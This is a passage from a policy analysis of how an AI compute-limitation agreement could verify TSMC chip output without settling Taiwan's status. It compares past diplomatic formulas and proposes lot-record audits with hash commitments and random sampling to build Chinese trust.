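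None of this applies outside the commission's procedures. China and Taiwan both attended an online meeting about boarding on 16 April 2026, according to WCPFC's *DRAFT Chair's Summary Report* (2026). In June, Chinese government ships conducted what Beijing called a "law-enforcement operation" east of Taiwan and radioed at least three Taiwanese commercial vessels to ask where they had come from and where they were going. On 1 July, Hsieh Ching-chin, a senior Taiwanese coast guard official, told lawmakers that Taiwanese ships should ignore Chinese requests to board and that the coast guard would put its own ships between the two sides' vessels if necessary, according to RANE's *Taiwan Coast Guard Official Pledges Intervention With Chinese Vessels, Raising Escalation Risks* (2026). GDN Online's *Taiwan ships should ignore boarding requests by China coast guard, Taipei says* reports that the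 June operation was Beijing's response to boundary talks between Japan and the Philippines over waters Beijing considers Chinese.

So China can respect careful wording about Taiwan in one forum while asserting jurisdiction over Taiwanese ships elsewhere. A good clause in a compute agreement would protect the inspections from the dispute over Taiwan's status, but it would not ease the dispute itself.

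### Where the wording failed

The best-known case where wording failed is at the World Health Organization (WHO). It admits only states as full members, but its director-general invited "Chinese Taipei" to observe the World Health Assembly every year from 2009 to 2016, mostly while Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT was president. Each invitation covered only that year's meeting. The 2016 invitation, sent after the DPP's Tsai Ing-wen had won the presidency, was the first to mention Resolution 2758. Taiwan has not been invited since.

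Yearly renewal hurt Taipei because it gave Beijing a chance each year to have conditions added to the letter, and later let the arrangement lapse without a vote to expel Taiwan.

In 2005, China and the WHO secretariat signed an unpublished memorandum of understanding on contacts with Taiwan. Leaked instructions for carrying it out show that WHO staff were to clear technical contacts with Beijing and refer to "Taiwan, China". In 2011, a Taiwanese legislator released an internal WHO memo from 2010 with instructions for staff to use "Taiwan, Province of China", although Taiwan was attending the assembly as "Chinese Taipei" at the time. The public name had little value when private instructions contradicted it, so a chip inspectorate should have to publish any understanding it reaches with a government about Taiwan.

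Taiwan has never been admitted to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and is open only to states. Taipei has said it will follow the rules, but the convention's inspectors do not visit Taiwan's plants. The exclusion also hurts Taiwan commercially. Members have been barred since 2000 from trading chemicals on the convention's second list with non-members, and they must obtain end-use certificates before exporting chemicals on its third list to them.

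Taiwanese companies therefore cannot legally buy chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and dyes as well as mustard gas, from suppliers in member countries. The loss is probably small, since most industrial chemicals are not on the convention's lists. The MIRI draft's presumption against trade with non-parties would do TSMC far more damage. China's membership of the convention covers Hong Kong, but Taipei would not accept the same arrangement.

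Beijing and Taipei have also made agreements directly, through two semi-official bodies, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and the mainland's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits. These bodies signed 23 agreements between 2008 and 2015, on subjects including flights, food safety, nuclear safety and product inspection, and avoided the question of status by signing in their own names. Their 2010 trade agreement let each side keep its preferred vocabulary by providing that differently worded passages in the copies have the same meaning. A similar provision could be useful in an inspection agreement with Chinese and English versions.

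These agreements depended on a political condition that their texts did not state. Beijing held that both sides had accepted in 1992 that there is one China, even if they understood the term differently. Tsai would not endorse this "1992 consensus" when she took office in May 2016, and the next month Beijing announced that it had suspended official contacts from her inauguration. Many of the agreements still have some effect, because airlines and customs officers can follow existing rules without new meetings. But nobody can amend them or settle a serious dispute, and in 2024 Beijing withdrew tariff cuts on 146 products covered by the trade agreement. Chip inspections would lead to disputes over yields and access every few months, so they could not continue for long if they relied on a channel that Beijing can close.

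### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The 2026 APEC leaders' meeting, which China hosted in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, was a demanding test of the name "Chinese Taipei". Beijing had said a year earlier that Taiwan's participation would have to respect the one-China principle and the 1991 memorandum. Taiwan took part as "Chinese Taipei", its usual name in APEC. Its envoy appears to have been Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, who also represented it at the 2007 meeting.

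Beijing had more to gain if every member attended than if one stayed away, since it wanted to present Xi as a host whom everyone would visit. The outcome is encouraging for a formula that was 35 years old. But the visa dispute in Cameroon in March showed that belonging to a body does not guarantee a member entry on acceptable terms to the country where it meets. That is another reason to base a chip inspectorate somewhere like Singapore.

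Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan when they met on 19 November. Hours earlier, Taiwan's government had said the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). According to Xinhua, Xi said Washington should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, counts the American stance on Taiwan among Beijing's recent gains.

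Trump said at the meeting that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence." Bill Clinton said much the same in Shanghai in 1998, and later administrations repeated it. But the State Department had removed the phrase from its fact sheet on Taiwan in February 2025, so hearing it from the president was a modest gain for Beijing.

Beijing would much prefer Washington to say that it "opposes" independence. By saying only that it does not support independence, Washington declines to help bring it about but can remain neutral about any outcome that the two sides reach peacefully. Opposing independence would mean taking a side, and Washington would have to object even if Beijing one day agreed to it. Much sooner than that, Beijing could quote an American president against the next AIT–TECRO agreement, including one on inspecting TSMC, because it applies the label "independence" to many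 ordinary dealings with Taipei.

A compute agreement would give Beijing an obvious opportunity to ask for that word. A president could say it without giving up any money or chips, and it need not appear in the agreement. A without-prejudice clause covers what the parties do under the treaty, but not what a leader says at the press conference afterwards. If Washington wants to keep Taiwan's status open, it will have to control its own statements as carefully as the agreement's text.

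### Which formulas lasted

| Arrangement | Taiwan's description | Who can end Taiwan's part in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC, from 1991 | Economy, "Chinese Taipei" | No single member, though the host controls access to meetings | Still a member |
| WTO, from 2002 | Separate customs territory | No single member | Still a member |
| WCPFC, from 2004 | Fishing entity, "Chinese Taipei" | No single member | Still a member |
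| World Health Assembly, 2009–2016 | Observer, "Chinese Taipei" | The director-general, by not renewing the invitation | Lapsed in 2017 |
| Agreements between Beijing and Taipei, 2008–2015 | Neither side named as a state | Either side, by stopping contacts | Partly in effect, no new ones |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Does not apply | Never admitted |

Joining early helped Taiwan mainly because it joined with Beijing or shortly after, so China could treat the arrangement as one of the terms of its own membership. International nuclear inspections in Taiwan also began before Beijing had a seat and could object. But Taiwan is not always included when a regime begins, and it was outside the chemical weapons regime from the start.

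The technical nature of a task offers only limited protection against disputes over Taiwan's status. Disease control and chemical accounting are at least as technical as fishing, yet Taiwan is excluded from the international bodies that handle them. Fisheries inspection became political as soon as it involved stopping ships. Calling a chip count "technical" would make it easier to defend in public, but it would not stop Beijing from treating access to TSMC as a question of sovereignty.

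Beijing's interests seem to matter more to whether Taiwan gets in. China wanted to join the WTO, and its fishing fleet would have lost out under catch limits that did not bind Taiwanese competitors. Beijing had no comparable need for Taiwan in the WHO. Membership rules also matter. Beijing opposes Taiwan's presence in any organisation open only to recognised sovereign states, according to Scoop's 2012 report *Taiwan To Attend International Events Despite China Protest*. All three bodies that admitted Taiwan had rules that could accommodate something other than a state.

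Taiwan's ability to stay in an arrangement seems to depend on not needing a renewed invitation. The change of government in 2016 was a fairly good test because it affected all these arrangements at once. Taiwan kept its seats in the WTO, APEC and the fisheries commission, where nobody had to renew them. It lost its place at the health assembly and its channel to Beijing, both of which depended on continuing goodwill. The pattern is clear enough to guide a drafter, although six cases cannot prove much and WTO members had other reasons not to expel a major trading economy.

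By these standards, a compute agreement is in a reasonably good starting position. Beijing would want the figures, and a new agreement could admit participants that are not states. Its inspection provisions could adapt the WTO's test almost directly and apply to "any authority that controls access to a listed facility". Taipei meets that description, and Beijing could sign the agreement without stating why Taipei does. The list could identify plants by company, street address and code number, and omit the country.

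Consent to inspections should last as long as the compute agreement, without annual renewal letters. If Taipei obtains a right to suspend access in a military crisis, the text should define what counts as one. Without these terms, each change of government in Taipei or Washington would reopen the bargain.

Under a text like this, American inspectors working through AIT and TECRO would add one more agreement to a long series, slightly supporting Taiwan's separate standing but hardly changing it. A neutral body that signed its own agreement with TECRO would support that standing more, and a commercial auditor would hardly support it at all. Beijing's claim would be stronger if inspectors needed Beijing's approval to visit Taiwan, if the plants were listed under "China", or if Washington made a stronger statement against Taiwanese independence in exchange for the deal. Washington could refuse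 all three, and none of them would make the chip count more accurate.

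## Would Beijing trust figures it did not gather?

A carefully worded agreement could let inspectors into TSMC's plants without settling Taiwan's status, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe their reports. Taipei is unlikely to accept any arrangement that lets Chinese officials see the production lines, so the figures would probably come from Washington, from Taipei and TSMC, or from a neutral inspectorate.

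Beijing would probably trust Taipei least, since it denies that the authorities there are a government and knows that they depend on American weapons. TSMC may be a little more believable, because it has plants in Nanjing and Shanghai that Beijing could close if it caught the company lying. But most of TSMC's sales are to American companies, so Washington has more influence over it than Beijing does.

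A neutral inspectorate would reduce Beijing's suspicion but not end it. In 1999, American officials admitted to reporters that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Chinese officials would want to know who had hired the inspectors at TSMC and who else could read their files.

### Washington's reasons to under-report

Suppose an agreement allows each side 5 million new AI chips a year and American companies obtain 5.5 million. Washington could hide the extra 500,000 by reporting only 5 million. It might do so as insurance if it suspected China of cheating. The US armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips and would not want Beijing to learn how many.

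Washington could lower the total without inventing any numbers. It could classify a processor as a graphics chip, assign some chips to a company in an allied country, or accept a low estimate of TSMC's yields. Officials could defend each choice separately, even if all of them favoured the United States.

A large lie would be risky, because sales, memory and production records could each expose it, and Washington could not be sure what Chinese intelligence already knew. Hiding half a million chips for years seems unlikely to work, though hiding ten thousand would be much easier.

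Beijing would have grounds for suspicion even if every figure were true, because it could not tell a true total from a false one if it saw only the total. If TSMC retested a batch of dies and found 20,000 more that worked, even an honest correction could look like an admission that the first total was false. The Commerce Department, which would probably supply the figures, also restricts China's access to chips. It already sees part of TSMC's order book through export controls, so Beijing would assume that any error was deliberate.

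Chinese officials also remember the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that Washington accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before Beijing agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the containers, with American experts advising the Saudis, and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise. Beijing could be sure the chemicals were not aboard because its own officials had helped search the ship, but they could not inspect TSMC themselves.

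### China's record with outside verification

China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to offer civilian nuclear sites for international inspection. Its 1985 announcement surprised other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

The resulting agreement, published in French as the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989), leaves China in control of what inspectors see. China lists the civilian facilities from which the agency may choose, and can add or remove sites as it sees fit. China must also approve each inspector, though the agency's Board can take up repeated refusals. China can ask inspectors to read sensitive design information on Chinese premises instead of taking it away.

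The list of facilities China has opened to foreign inspection has grown from nine in 2004 to 30, including a uranium enrichment plant, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Beijing evidently accepts foreign inspectors at sensitive industrial sites that it has selected. But these inspections reassure other countries about China, so they are poor evidence of whether Beijing would believe a report about someone else.

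The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban is a closer comparison. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes about 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear test. China has agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists six of the stations as certified. Stations around the world, including American ones, send their data to Vienna, where members can obtain the raw measurements. Chinese scientists therefore already use data that other governments' stations collected. They can compare that data with readings from their own instruments because a large explosion shakes the ground in many countries at once, but no instrument in Beijing can detect a wafer in Hsinchu.

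Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited China several hundred times since 1997. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says a visit typically includes a tour, a physical inspection and a review of the plant's records. A visit to a packaging plant might be similar. In July 2023, the same inspectorate confirmed that the United States had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, and China, like other members, relied mainly on the inspectorate's reports. This is the best precedent for Beijing accepting a neutral body's findings about the United States. But chemical weapons had lost most of their military value by then, and a few undeclared American shells would have mattered far less to China than a large hidden stock of AI chips.

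American officials can check exported goods at Chinese companies under the 2004 understanding, on visits that China's Ministry of Commerce arranges and its officials attend. Washington complained of long delays, and in February 2022 BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American companies to export to them. Under a rule BIS added that October, if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start to put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move the company to its main trade blacklist. The ministry then arranged more visits, and BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the list in August 2023. So Beijing will admit American officials when Chinese companies would lose trade if it refused. Since the Americans were checking Chinese buyers, the dispute is more relevant to inspections of China's own fabs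 than to whether Beijing would believe figures about TSMC.

China's dispute with Japan over treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant is less encouraging. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to release the water met international safety standards. China rejected that conclusion and banned Japanese seafood when the release began. In September 2024 it accepted a monitoring arrangement under the IAEA that let Chinese scientists take their own samples. Their tests found nothing abnormal, and China lifted the ban for most of Japan in June 2025. It stopped the imports again that November, during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

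Beijing had therefore refused to rely on the IAEA, whose inspections in Taiwan it tolerates, until Chinese scientists could test samples of the water themselves. Even their results did not protect the trade from a dispute about Taiwan. But Beijing lost little by rejecting the IAEA's findings, whereas it could lose a limit on American computing power by rejecting every figure about TSMC.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

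On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator asked the company to explain possible backdoors, hidden ways to control a device or read its data.

American policy had prompted the summons. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips.

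Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building them in would help hackers. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had nevertheless discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

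Later events gave Beijing more reason to worry about tracking. A senior American official said Washington was discussing software or physical changes to chips that would help locate them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Tom's Hardware covered a report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers. Nvidia then developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

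In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored a chip-tracking bill, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the bill's requirements were feasible. Nvidia's industry association had publicly called them "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Foster's account does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because locating a chip is different from switching it off, but it would still make a Chinese official less inclined to accept the next American assurance.

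Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, so distrust may not be its only motive in the H20 dispute. In 2023, while Washington was tightening its chip controls, Beijing failed the American memory maker Micron in a security review that took seven weeks. A false production figure also poses a different risk from a backdoor, which could let an outsider shut down a Chinese data centre. Still, the H20 case suggests that Beijing would reject American-made counting equipment at TSMC, even if it were tamper-proof, unless Chinese engineers had examined the design.

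### Making shared results easier to believe

Inspectors could give Beijing a record for each production lot instead of a quarterly total. A lot is a group of wafers, usually 25, that moves through the fab together. Its record would list the wafers started, the good dies, the scrap and the packaging plant that received the dies. Thousands of lot records are harder to falsify than a single total, because they have to agree with one another and with the packaging plants' records.

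These records would also reveal TSMC's yields, so Taipei would not want copies in Beijing. TSMC could keep the full records in Taiwan and let a neutral auditor read them there. Beijing would have little basis for calling this unreasonable, since its agreement with the IAEA protects sensitive Chinese designs the same way.

The auditor should send its reports to Washington and Beijing at the same moment. This would keep Washington from editing figures before Beijing saw them, but it would not prevent the fab from supplying false data. Taipei may want to remove secrets from each report first, which would give Beijing reason to suspect Taipei as well as Washington. Taipei would do better to approve a standard format once and then let out all reports in that format without reviewing them.

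Beijing could also choose which lots the auditor checks. TSMC would have to commit to its records before it learned the choice, which is easy to do with cryptography. When a lot is finished, TSMC's computers would calculate a hash of its record, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the record later. They would add random data before the calculation so that nobody could work out the record from the hash. TSMC would then send the hashes to Washington and Beijing.

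Months later, Beijing would send the auditor a list of lot numbers. The auditor would open those records, confirm that the hashes still matched, and compare the contents with the logs of the test machines, the packaging plant's arrivals and the stored scrap. It would tell both governments only whether everything agreed. Beijing could pick most of the lots at random and a few because its intelligence agencies doubted them, and it would not have to say which were which.

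Beijing has diplomatic relations with Seoul, so the South Korean government could give it figures on SK Hynix's and Samsung's memory shipments without going through Washington or Taipei. Beijing could compare these figures with TSMC's packaging records and with estimates made outside Taiwan. It might suspect collusion because South Korea is an American ally, but falsifying the count would then require help from another government and two more companies.

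Letting Beijing choose which lots to test would probably add the most credibility. Lot records that nobody can test only repeat the same claim in more detail, and memory figures are too imprecise to reveal a small lie.

### What a check of 150 records would find

If 2 per cent of the lot records are false, each record that the auditor opens at random has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The chance that 150 of them are all true is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The auditor therefore finds at least one false record with a probability of about 95 per cent:

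chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number checked)

Whether 2 per cent is a small enough share depends on how many chips it could hide. Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 lots of AI dies a year. With 25 wafers per lot, and the 60 dies per wafer and 70 per cent yield from the earlier fab example, each lot yields 1,050 good dies. The easiest large fraud would be to record a good lot as scrap and send its dies elsewhere.

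| False lot records | Share of all lots | Good dies hidden | Chance that a check of 150 finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 | 2.76% | 290,000 | 98.5% |
| 200 | 2% | 210,000 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 52,500 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,500 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,050 | 1.5% |

If each die becomes one H100-class chip, the fraud in the first row would provide enough chips for one 100-day run at the looser of the proposed limits, and an auditor who checked 150 records would almost certainly find it. A single false record could hide enough chips for three runs at the stricter limit in the MIRI draft, and the auditor would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that record.

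Repeated checks help with the cases in between. If 0.5 per cent of the records are false in every quarter, an auditor who checks 150 records each quarter has a 53 per cent chance of finding a false one in a single quarter and a 95 per cent chance over four. All these figures hold only if the auditor recognises a false record on opening it, so the auditor also needs access to the scrap and the machine logs.

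The calculation fails completely if whole lots are missing from the records, because the auditor cannot sample a lot that is not on the list. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Taiwan and elsewhere. Baker recounts that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, because the IAEA's system at the time concentrated on declared facilities.

Purchases of blank wafers could reveal missing lots. If suppliers delivered 260,000 wafers, TSMC recorded starting 250,000, and another 2,000 are in storage, then 8,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to 320 lots or 336,000 good dies. Inspectors could also check the lithography machines' logs and look for gaps in the lot numbers. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Such an estimate would be too rough to reveal a few hundred missing lots, but it could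 show whether a fab had much more capacity than it declared.

TSMC could also disguise AI lots as phone processors, and the wafer totals would still balance. Beijing should therefore be able to choose from every lot made with the same process, whatever the product.

An auditor could also take chips from data centres and trace them back to a lot, using the same documents that Avellar and Grunewald propose for following a random sample of exported chips from manufacturer to final building. If 2 per cent of the chips in those data centres came from unrecorded lots, tracing a random 150 would give the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but the sample would not include chips in secret buildings.

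Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking claims about chip production. Before speaking to an auditor, Taiwanese engineers would need legal protection and an assurance that their own government would not treat them as informants for Beijing.

### What Washington would want in return

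Washington would want at least as much information about Chinese production as it gave about TSMC. It would ask for wafer, yield and scrap records from SMIC's advanced lines, packaging records for Huawei's processors, and output figures from CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory. It would also want to visit fabs that China had not declared.

The safeguards agreement would be a poor model for inspections on the Chinese side, because Beijing can remove sites from its list. With a voluntary list of chip fabs, Beijing could leave out the plant that Washington most wanted to see.

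Beijing might answer that the side with more chips should disclose more. It makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it is not "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller. The ministry also says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take each country's security into account.

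American sanctions would be a more practical obstacle. SMIC and Huawei are both on Washington's trade blacklist, and an American inspector at SMIC would see which foreign machines and spare parts its production lines depended on. BIS could then stop the suppliers from selling to SMIC. Beijing would be foolish to allow such inspections without a firm rule against using inspection data for export controls. The IAEA is not allowed to pass what it learns in China to any other government, and a neutral inspectorate could adopt the same rule. American inspectors could promise to keep the information from BIS, but Beijing would have little reason to believe them.

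For these reasons, Beijing would be very unlikely to open its fabs to American officials in return for reports about TSMC. It might offer reports of its own in exchange, but Washington would gain little from Chinese figures it could not check, given how widely outside estimates of Huawei's output vary.

The two governments could instead have the same neutral auditor apply the same rules at TSMC and SMIC. Beijing would choose which lots the auditor opens in Taiwan, and Washington would choose which it opens on the mainland, so neither Chinese officials at TSMC's Taiwanese plants nor American officials at SMIC's would be needed. The governments could also trade visits outside Taiwan, with Chinese inspectors going to TSMC's site in Arizona and Americans to a SMIC fab in Shanghai. The Arizona visits will be more useful to Beijing once packaging starts there, but Congress would probably resist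 admitting Chinese officials at any stage.

Either exchange would be easier to begin before a cap on chips depended on it. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Washington and Beijing could start by exchanging lot records and letting the auditor sample them for a year or two. If the auditor found false records during that time, neither side would have given up any chips.
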